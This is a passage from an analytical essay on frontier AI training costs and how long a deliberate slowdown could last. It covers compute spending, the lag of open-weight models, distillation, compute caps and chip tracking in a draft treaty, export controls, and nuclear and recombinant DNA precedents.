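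Nobody has published a comparable figure for staff, but an upper limit can be calculated. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion. Computing accounted for $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for customers, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff, marketing and everything else. Even if all of that had been researchers' pay, staff would have made up about 41 percent of development costs. The true percentage must be lower, unless researchers received very large amounts of stock, which the total may leave out.

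### Data centres and long contracts

A frontier developer also needs a data centre to house its chips. One that draws a gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI. The chips and servers for GPT-3 cost about $92 million on the estimate given earlier, or roughly one four-hundredth of that $38 billion.

Developers mostly rent this capacity and commit to it years in advance. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $807 billion, and the company left its own total blank in the public prospectus. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters took the lower figure from an earlier, confidential prospectus, while the higher one adds up deals on very different terms, some of them conditional. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567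 billion on compute*, gives a third total and reports that Anthropic also plans its own data centres. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace.

Investors have so far been willing to cover the difference. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In November, the company was offering about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before costs (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

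| What the money buys | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final run | $40M | estimate (Cottier and colleagues) |
| Costliest known final run, to July 2026 | hundreds of millions | estimate (Poleg, from Epoch's data) |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5B | estimate (Denain and Wu) |
| Anthropic's research computing, 2025 | $4.1B | press report (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93B | estimate from company accounts (Tom's Hardware) |
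| Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95B | company accounts |
| One-gigawatt data centre | $38B to build and equip | estimate (Epoch AI) |

### Who can pay

Epoch AI (2026) lists the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023, and DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million. Among the companies that can pay for frontier research, the biggest budget evidently does not determine which one leads. Anthropic almost certainly had far less computing power than OpenAI, yet by the end of September 2026 its Claude Opus 5.5 led one of the main rankings of ability.

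China's six leading AI companies are close behind in ability, but together they earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

All of these developers depend on a few suppliers. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs (which it gets partly through the chip company Broadcom), Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these designs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A decision by Google to slow down could therefore affect Anthropic too. Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceXAI, another competitor, for up to $120.5 billion.

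However, more than five organisations may be able to join in. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier developers, so some companies already have many chips that they use for other things. The supply of new chips is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025.

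But new entrants have to compete for that supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year but found the industry short of capacity, because use grows faster than the price of computing falls. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing three- to fourfold.

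### The same ability for less money

A fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. Cottier's calculation that a much smaller model could match GPT-3 is a good illustration, because the saving needs no new chips. He used the formula that DeepMind's researchers published in 2022, which predicts the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

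The first term is loss that no model can avoid. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 ≈ 2.00

Most of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of text. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens gets

1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17 ≈ 2.00

By the 6ND rule, training this smaller model takes 1.05 × 10²³ operations instead of 3.1 × 10²³. Cottier estimated that its final training run in 2022 would have cost about $290,000 for a developer that owned its chips and $960,000 for one that rented them. He had estimated $12 million for the original. The smaller model would also be much cheaper to run, though equal loss on ordinary text does not guarantee equal skill at every task.

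Newer chips lower the price again. By Denain and Wu's formula, the same run would cost between $130,000 and $590,000 at their prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China. A small company or a well-funded university group could afford that.

Training a model as good as GPT-2 now costs very little by comparison. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported that his program nanochat could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of standard tests in about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. He put the cost of training the original in 2019 at about $43,000, so the price had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Within a few months he had cut it to under $50. These prices cover a single successful run and leave out the work of Karpathy and others who tuned the recipe, though anyone can now use that recipe for free.

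### Why the largest spenders still arrive first

Small developers usually don't catch up with large ones even when computing gets cheaper, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. It rises when chips give more operations per dollar and when better methods get more out of each operation.

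An increase in efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget buys more performance. A university may reach last year's frontier, but the company with the biggest budget uses the same improvement to go further, so new abilities appear first among the largest spenders and reach everyone else later.

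The earlier formula for a second developer's wait, h × log₂(B₁/B₂), also gives this lag if the halving time h accounts for both better methods and cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a figure that chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and Ho and colleagues found that better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months. Together these halve the cost of reaching a given level of capability about every six months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is then 1.7 years behind, and one with a hundredth is 3.3 years behind. At Karpathy's slower rate, a halving about every nine months, the lags are 2.5 and 5 years.

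Cheaper computing doesn't change the gap between the leaders and smaller developers as long as the ratio of their budgets stays the same. In practice, the leaders' budgets have grown faster, which widens the gap. Leaders may also widen it by keeping their best methods to themselves, whereas in the basic model everyone gets every improvement. Smaller developers can narrow it by renting or downloading language models that they could never have trained.

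The leader's advantage disappears, however, when performance hits a ceiling. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, and spending more on the problem now gains almost nothing. Language models in general have not yet reached such a ceiling, but they have for particular uses. For example, a company that wants to sort its customers' emails has little need for a frontier model.

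Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities, like useful ones, will probably appear first in the models of a few large spenders, and that there will be a period before others can reproduce them. Restraint by those few can work as a means of delay during that period, but it becomes steadily harder afterwards. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2030, a level that was still close to the frontier in 2025.

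### Open-weight models are closer than their budgets suggest

In 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models were generally about four months behind the best closed ones. The lag is longer in hacking and other computer security tasks. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of these skills was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

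These lags are surprisingly short. By Denain and Wu's figures, Z.ai spent about $27 million on final runs in a year when OpenAI spent about $500 million, nearly 19 times as much. With costs halving every six months, the formula above implies that Z.ai should be about two years behind. One would expect a lag of four to seven months from a developer with about half the leader's budget.

Measurement error may explain part of the difference. The spending figures are from 2024 and 2025, and Z.ai's figure leaves out the cost of chips it owns. OpenAI's $500 million paid for several models, some of which did little to advance the frontier. Test scores may also overstate the abilities of models whose developers prepared them for the tests.

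Copying from stronger models probably explains some of the rest. GPT-3's followers learned from the leaders' papers and results, but a company can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, that would be about 26 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 trained on. That is far too little to replace ordinary training, but OpenAI's InstructGPT showed that a small amount of good fine-tuning data can greatly improve a model.

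Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in the accounts. A company that learns from the leaders which ideas work can skip many experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its research spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, with more than twice OpenAI's share, but Z.ai hardly differs from OpenAI. Even MiniMax's result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video generator, Hailuo. Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide. Their test also can't detect distillation by a company that keeps running as many experiments as before.

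The delay gained from a pause depends heavily on how much Z.ai relies on copying to stay close to the leaders. If it would stay four to seven months behind regardless of what the leaders did, a pause by every leading developer would gain only that long before Z.ai caught up with an open-weight model and kept going. If Z.ai is close mainly because it follows the leaders, it would slow down soon after they stopped, because it would have nothing new to learn from. On its own budget, it might then need closer to the two years in the formula to take the next step. The truth is probably in between, and the observed lag is best treated as the shortest plausible estimate of the delay.

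### Does a high price make restraint easier?

The case that high costs make a delay easier now rests mainly on how few developers can pay them. Frontier research costs billions of dollars a year, so an agreement among five developers would cover most of it, and a sixth would need years and a great deal of money to build the same capacity. By contrast, two graduate students copied GPT-2 with donated computing.

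The same cost gives each developer a strong reason to keep going. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in a June 2026 post (quoted in Willison 2026) that a frontier model earns back much of its cost in the few months after its release. Then competitors catch up and prices fall, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which a developer can make its money. If that window lasts four months, a week's delay removes about 6 percent of it.

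Ball's argument is strong when a single company holds back a finished model, because its competitors' release dates don't change. It is much weaker when all developers wait, because the whole earning period then starts later without getting shorter, and the models already on sale earn money for longer. Ball's argument is therefore a reason for developers to refuse to slow down alone, and perhaps to welcome a rule that also binds their rivals. Anthropic appears to take this position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow frontier development by itself, because the effort has to include the whole industry.

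Long contracts add to the pressure. According to Reuters, Anthropic will owe about 80 percent of its $518 billion in computing contracts whether or not it uses the computing. At the late 2026 rate, its computing costs nearly $800 million a week, and it would still have to pay most of that during a pause.

But chips that stop training one model can do other work. Anthropic uses a single pool of computing for research and customers, and it says that customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If it stopped a training run and gave the chips to customers, its income might well rise for a while, and the loss would come later, when a rival had a better model. Pausing training is therefore cheaper in the short run than withholding a finished model. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO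 filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns, while it was preparing to sell shares.

It is unclear how long investors would tolerate this. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to automate the research that produces better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A developer that has raised money on that promise can explain a delay of weeks to its investors much more easily than a delay of years.

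The high cost of frontier research makes the AI industry important enough that governments want to protect it, but it also concentrates the industry in few enough companies that governments can control it. Ball cites the view of David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief official for AI, that building data centres is essential to the American economy. A government that believes this will hesitate to do anything that leaves them idle. Yet Ball was objecting to that same government's control over which companies could use the best models. He argued that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved customers.

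### Which capabilities are out of the bag?

The table sorts abilities by who could still withhold them in late 2026. The costs are for one final run and leave out experiments.

| Level of ability | Cost to train now | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | under $100 | nobody |
| GPT-3 | roughly $130,000 to $590,000 | nobody |
| GPT-4 | at most tens of millions | nobody, since better open-weight models are available |
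| Closed frontier of four to seven months earlier | tens of millions for a developer that can learn from the leaders | nobody, where an open-weight model has matched it |
| Current frontier | hundreds of millions or more, plus billions for research | about five developers and their suppliers |
| Next frontier | unknown | the same developers, who may not know how to build it yet |

The entry for GPT-4 is based on what the Chinese companies spent. The final training runs for all the models MiniMax released in 2025 cost about $32 million in total, less than GPT-4's run alone, and the best of those models were clearly better than GPT-4.

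The "cat out of the bag" argument is right for the first four rows. The parameters are on too many disks for anyone to recall them, and even if every copy vanished, dozens of organisations could train a replacement. The argument fails for the last two rows, where the knowledge is partly secret and only a handful of companies have the necessary computing. The boundary keeps moving, though. At the pace of 2026, abilities that only closed models had in October would appear in downloadable models between February and May 2027.

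## How long could a deliberate delay last today?

If American developers alone stopped, the delay would probably last about six months, until the nearest Chinese company caught up. If Chinese developers stopped too, it might last a couple of years. Both estimates come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The MIRI team wants to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every intellectual task, for decades if necessary. It thinks this would take worldwide limits on both computing power and research.

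### Grace's reply to "it can't be done"

Katja Grace noticed that many people who feared AI might kill everyone would try almost anything except slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that they were wrong to dismiss the idea, though she only tentatively favoured slowing AI down.

She first argues that people leave many valuable technologies undeveloped or develop them slowly. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and a vaccine against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. A technology can also be delayed without anyone objecting to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

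Penicillin is weak evidence about delaying AI today, because it was neglected and frontier AI no longer is. Cloning and genetically modifying humans are better examples, because many countries have held back from them without a treaty, even though Grace thinks they would make a country more competitive. But a country that declines to clone people loses little in the next year if another country goes ahead, whereas a company that stops training models can lose its customers within months.

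She also argued that coordination rarely requires a world government. People can make the same choice because they each see the same danger, because others would disapprove if they didn't, or because separate countries pass similar laws. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence for this.

The blogger Scott Alexander had collected the main objections to a slowdown. It would hold back the most careful developers and let reckless ones win, worldwide coordination looked extremely hard, and campaigning for a slowdown would turn friendly AI researchers into enemies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought that if the cautious laboratories backed off, Facebook's would destroy the world about a year later. Grace accepted that huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but she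 thought those years could still be valuable because public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly. She also complained that people tend to treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

### When is it better to race?

Grace's answer to the first objection uses a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In this basic arms race, building is always the better choice. She then added a chance that building destroys everything both players have. If that chance is p, a player's average result is:

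| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

Grace worked through the case p = 0.5, where each player does best by copying the other. This is also true for any p between 0.45 and 0.9. Below that range both players should build, and above it neither should. Within the range, if both hold back, neither has a reason to start building.

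The payoffs are invented, as Grace says, and ten units is a small loss to assign to human extinction. If each player lost 100 units from destruction, mutual restraint would be stable when the risk of destruction was about 8 percent or higher. She reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent.

So a race isn't inevitable, even between selfish players. But each will hold back only if it believes that the danger is real and that the other is holding back too. In this game, a developer who puts the risk at 1 percent will still build, and so will one who suspects the rival of cheating. Most proposals for an enforced delay are meant to solve the second problem.

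### Caps, chip tracking and inspections

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them, and the technical means of checking compliance. The usual rule is a compute threshold, above which training needs permission or is illegal. The threshold can apply to the total number of operations in a training run or to the speed of the hardware.

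To check that nobody is exceeding the threshold, inspectors would first locate the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centres, because only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors would then rule out sites too small for a large training run and monitor the rest. Ruling out small sites is getting harder, since developers are learning to spread one run over several sites. A group of sites with 5,000 chips each might together complete a run too large for any one of them.

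The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is about three times GPT-3's training compute, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 500 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train a new one with today's frontier methods at today's scale.

No one would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40 percent utilisation, they would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in five years. A group hiding that many chips could therefore easily break the approval rule, but could not easily break the ban.

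The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure or threatening sanctions. The draft leaves existing chips and factories in place so that people can keep using AI, but this would also let a country that abandoned the agreement resume training quickly. If governments scrapped the chips and factories, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more.

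The draft also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is the most intrusive part of the plan. Scher and colleagues say they are not happy about it but included it because better methods would otherwise make up for the missing computing power.

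Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) deals with the same problem by letting an international agency lower the limit as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, the agency would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ to 10²² within 4.2 years just to keep the best legal model from improving.

### What companies and governments have agreed to

Nobody has agreed to such a delay. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which followed a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

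Grace's guess about the ten leaders is now being partly tested. Several of them say they favour a slower pace, but the slowdowns so far, such as the voluntary pauses of 2026, have mostly lasted weeks. Embedded evaluators could make a later pause easier to trust, because they would see training runs that outsiders can't, but they don't slow development by themselves.

The US government opposes a slowdown. In *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026), the Associated Press reported that President Trump had ruled out slowing AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. The companies were the five largest frontier developers and Nvidia, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). The accord contains no cap, although one meeting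 could bring together nearly everyone whose consent an American cap would need.

Talks with China are at an early stage. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries have announced no limit on training. Still, the MIRI team proposes to reach its treaty in stages, starting with measures that increase confidence and transparency, and an incident channel could be one of these.

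### What would a cap on training compute buy?

Suppose governments did freeze the largest training runs at today's size. Developers could still increase effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If methods improve by a factor of m each year, and training compute would otherwise grow fivefold, the time needed to reach 100 times today's effective compute is

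with the cap: ln(100) / ln(m) years

without the cap: ln(100) / ln(5m) years

Fivefold growth a year is slightly faster than the 4.1-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. The target of 100 is arbitrary, but changing it would lengthen or shorten every time in the table by the same proportion.

| Yearly improvement in methods | With the cap | Without the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
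| 3 times | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.35 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 4 months |

A cap causes a shorter delay when methods improve faster, because computing then contributes less of the progress. The delay is also shorter if computing would have grown more slowly without the cap. With threefold growth in both, for example, the delay is 2.1 years instead of 2.5.

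MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would last longer because it is far below the frontier. To match Grok 4 within that limit, developers would need methods 500 times as efficient as those used for Grok 4. Getting there would take 5.7 years from Grok 4's release in July 2025 if efficiency improves threefold a year, 3.5 years if it improves sixfold, and 1.5 years if it improves sixtyfold. These figures assume that research into more efficient methods continues, which the draft treaty would try to prevent.

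### Why the estimated rates differ by a factor of 20

The rate of three is the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, expressed as a yearly factor. They measured only how well models predicted text, so their figure leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, such as RLHF or training a model to reason before it answers.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability by test scores instead. Most tests are useful for only a short time, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. The team therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests, using the equation

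score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α describes how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models took several of the same tests, the equation can put all of them on one scale, even two that have no test in common.

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, methods improve sixfold a year in the main version of this analysis, with intervals for different families of models running from twofold to 50-fold. Two other approaches in the same study gave tenfold and 20-fold a year.

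The highest figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, it measures how fast the computing needed to reach that level fell, using only models that needed less than any before them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the requirement fell by a weighted average factor of about 60 a year across all levels, with a median of 16. The weights were subjective, and the results for single levels ranged from 2 to almost 30,000. MIRI's overall guess for the following year is a factor of 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

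A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong thought that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 had distorted the results, because their developers had used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods. Without the two models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader accepted that this objection was wrong, but still thought the method unreliable. Developers may also prepare newer models for the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

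Another problem with using the 60-fold rate in the table is that it measures how quickly followers catch up with a level somebody has already reached. Those followers can learn from a larger model, which nobody would build under a cap. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast capped developers would move beyond today's frontier, though it may be a good guide to how soon small groups could reach it.

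Epoch AI's best guess is that methods become about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Even that looks high when GPT-2 is compared with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released almost six years later, in December 2024. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain this. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help more as models get larger.

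### Would methods improve as fast under a cap?

The table assumes that a cap does not affect research on methods. But researchers test new methods by running experiments, which take computing power. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI treaty, measured how much in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

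Many of the improvements took little computation to develop. All the experiments in the transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation, because they calculate the same result more efficiently and so can be tested without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's data among many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

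Barnett then asked which of the 36 improvements researchers could still have developed under a cap on computing. About half would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more computing than GPT-2's training took, or more than eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

This may understate the effect of a cap, because the papers leave out most of the failed experiments, as well as later work by other people to check that an idea still helped in larger models. Losing half of the improvements could also reduce progress by much more or much less than half, since Barnett did not measure how useful each one was. On the other hand, researchers with little computing would use it more carefully and look for ideas that take little computing to test.

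The experiments are also getting larger. Among improvements that needed significant computing, the amount used grew about 2.5 times a year. If this continues, the typical improvement of this kind will take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, which is MIRI's upper limit. A cap that would barely have slowed research in 2020 could then slow it a good deal.

A cap on training compute could also slow progress because the advantage of the best methods grows with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's benefit at 10 to 50 times at large scale. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that most of the gain since the LSTM came from the transformer and from the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind found in 2022. If so, some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas comes from old ones, whose advantage grows as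 developers spend more on compute. A cap would stop that growth. If this halved the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, the capped times in the table would double, from 4.2 years to 8.4 in the first row.

Better training data may improve models without more computing. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by scale alone. A cap on computing would probably still slow progress in methods, but nobody knows whether the slowdown would be a tenth or more than half.

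### Are experiments or researchers the bottleneck?

If computing becomes scarce, a developer might hire more researchers to choose experiments more carefully. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well this works. If it is above 1, additional researchers can largely replace the missing computing, but if it is below 1, they soon run out of useful things to do without more computing.

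Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They examined how each company's mix of staff and computing changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that researchers can replace computing quite well. Their second model measured computing by the number of nearly frontier-size experiments a company could run. It gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. On this estimate, additional researchers achieve almost nothing without additional large experiments.

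The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The second model suggests that the form of a cap matters. If governments limit only the size of a single training run, a company can use its spare chips for more experiments at the largest permitted size, and methods might improve faster than before. A limit on a company's total computation or on its chips would also restrict those experiments. Barnett considers both of these stricter limits, and MIRI's draft combines monitored chips with a ban on the research itself.

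AI systems that do research could shorten a delay considerably. A cap on training would not stop a developer from running many copies of an existing model as researchers. Better methods can reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies, which find further improvements. Whether this process speeds up depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of total effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

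If those estimates are right, a cap on training looks weak. If AI systems doing research tripled the pace of progress in the first row of the table, developers would reach the target in 1.4 years instead of 4.2. But the same paper concludes from the limited data available that such an acceleration isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier models, and it is unclear whether they must. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several other possible bottlenecks, including tasks that still need people and the computing required to run the AI researchers. Epoch AI leans towards the view that computing will be a strong bottleneck, but doesn't rule out an explosion.

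This is why MIRI argues for stopping early. Once a model can do AI research, limiting training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require much closer monitoring of chips.

### What have export controls achieved?

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of whether limiting computing power can delay AI development, although they are meant to hold back one country rather than the whole field.

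The MIRI team estimates that China is only about six months behind. Epoch found that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lag by four to seven months.

It is hard to say how much of this lag the controls caused. Chinese developers were already behind before 2022, they earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody can observe how they would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. The restrictions also took effect gradually, because companies had existing stocks and Nvidia could at first legally sell them modified chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of the modified chips.

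Even if a shortage of chips explained the whole lag, we could not tell how severe the shortage was without knowing how fast methods improve. If better methods make up for the missing computing, the earlier formula for a second developer's wait implies that a six-month lag corresponds to a shortfall in computing of 1.7 times if methods improve threefold a year, 2.4 times at sixfold, and almost 8 times at sixtyfold. The same lag could therefore mean that controls hardly matter or that they deprive Chinese developers of most of the computing they would otherwise use.

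Barnett's results suggest that export controls do little to slow research on methods in China, because developers there already have enough hardware for most of the experiments. The controls are more likely to limit how large a model Chinese developers can train and how many customers they can serve. Because the controls don't restrict the leading American developers, Chinese developers can still learn from American models. Epoch AI thinks this helped DeepSeek come close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months. A cap that also applied to the leading American developers would remove that help and could cause a longer delay.

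### Two precedents

Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret, and governments later tried to control the materials for a bomb. The two efforts lasted very different lengths of time.

In early 1939, soon after German chemists announced the discovery of fission, the physicist Leo Szilárd asked colleagues not to publish results on whether fission released extra neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurements in March anyway, and Szilárd's colleagues in New York followed with theirs. The agreement failed within weeks because the experiment was cheap and any one group could end the secrecy by publishing.

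A second attempt to keep fission research secret began in 1940, when Europe was at war. American journals still accepted papers on fission, so that authors could prove they had been first, but delayed publishing them. Grace notes that Szilárd also suggested paying scientists who gave up credit in the short term. The secrecy lasted until 1945, but it was imperfect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

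Control of the materials has lasted much longer. The United States spent about $2 billion on the first atomic bombs, most of it on factories to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. By then the knowledge was available to any capable country. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, partly because making the material takes large, expensive plants that other countries can detect and inspect. Treaties and security guarantees also helped.

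The pause on recombinant DNA had no such physical barrier. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, such as those that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. An ordinary molecular biology laboratory could have done them. Even so, the pause held for about seven months, with no known violations, until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules in February 1975.

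The biologists succeeded where Szilárd first failed because they asked for little. They asked researchers to pause only a few types of experiment, and they planned a conference to decide what should follow. The field was small, its leading researchers had signed the request, and public agencies paid for much of the work. A competitor who waited lost a few months at most. The pause is weak evidence about whether researchers would have held back for ten years if there had been a large market for their work.

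| Restraint | What it took to break it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Szilárd's first request, 1939 | ordinary physics equipment | weeks |
| Secrecy in American journals, from 1940 | a researcher or journal willing to publish, or a spy | about five years |
| Control of fissile material | large, detectable factories | decades, with nine nuclear-armed states |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | an ordinary biology laboratory | seven months, then safety rules |

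Frontier AI in 2026 is closer in cost to the bomb than to recombinant DNA, and a few companies make the chips it needs. But chips are used all over the world for harmless purposes, and the number needed for a given model falls by perhaps two-thirds or more every year, which is not true of the plutonium needed for a bomb. Sixteen hidden H100s running for a year perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/2,500 of what Grok 4 took. Better methods would close that gap about seven years after Grok 4's release in July 2025 if they improved threefold a year, a little over four years after it at sixfold, and less than two years after it at the sixtyfold rate MIRI measured for followers.
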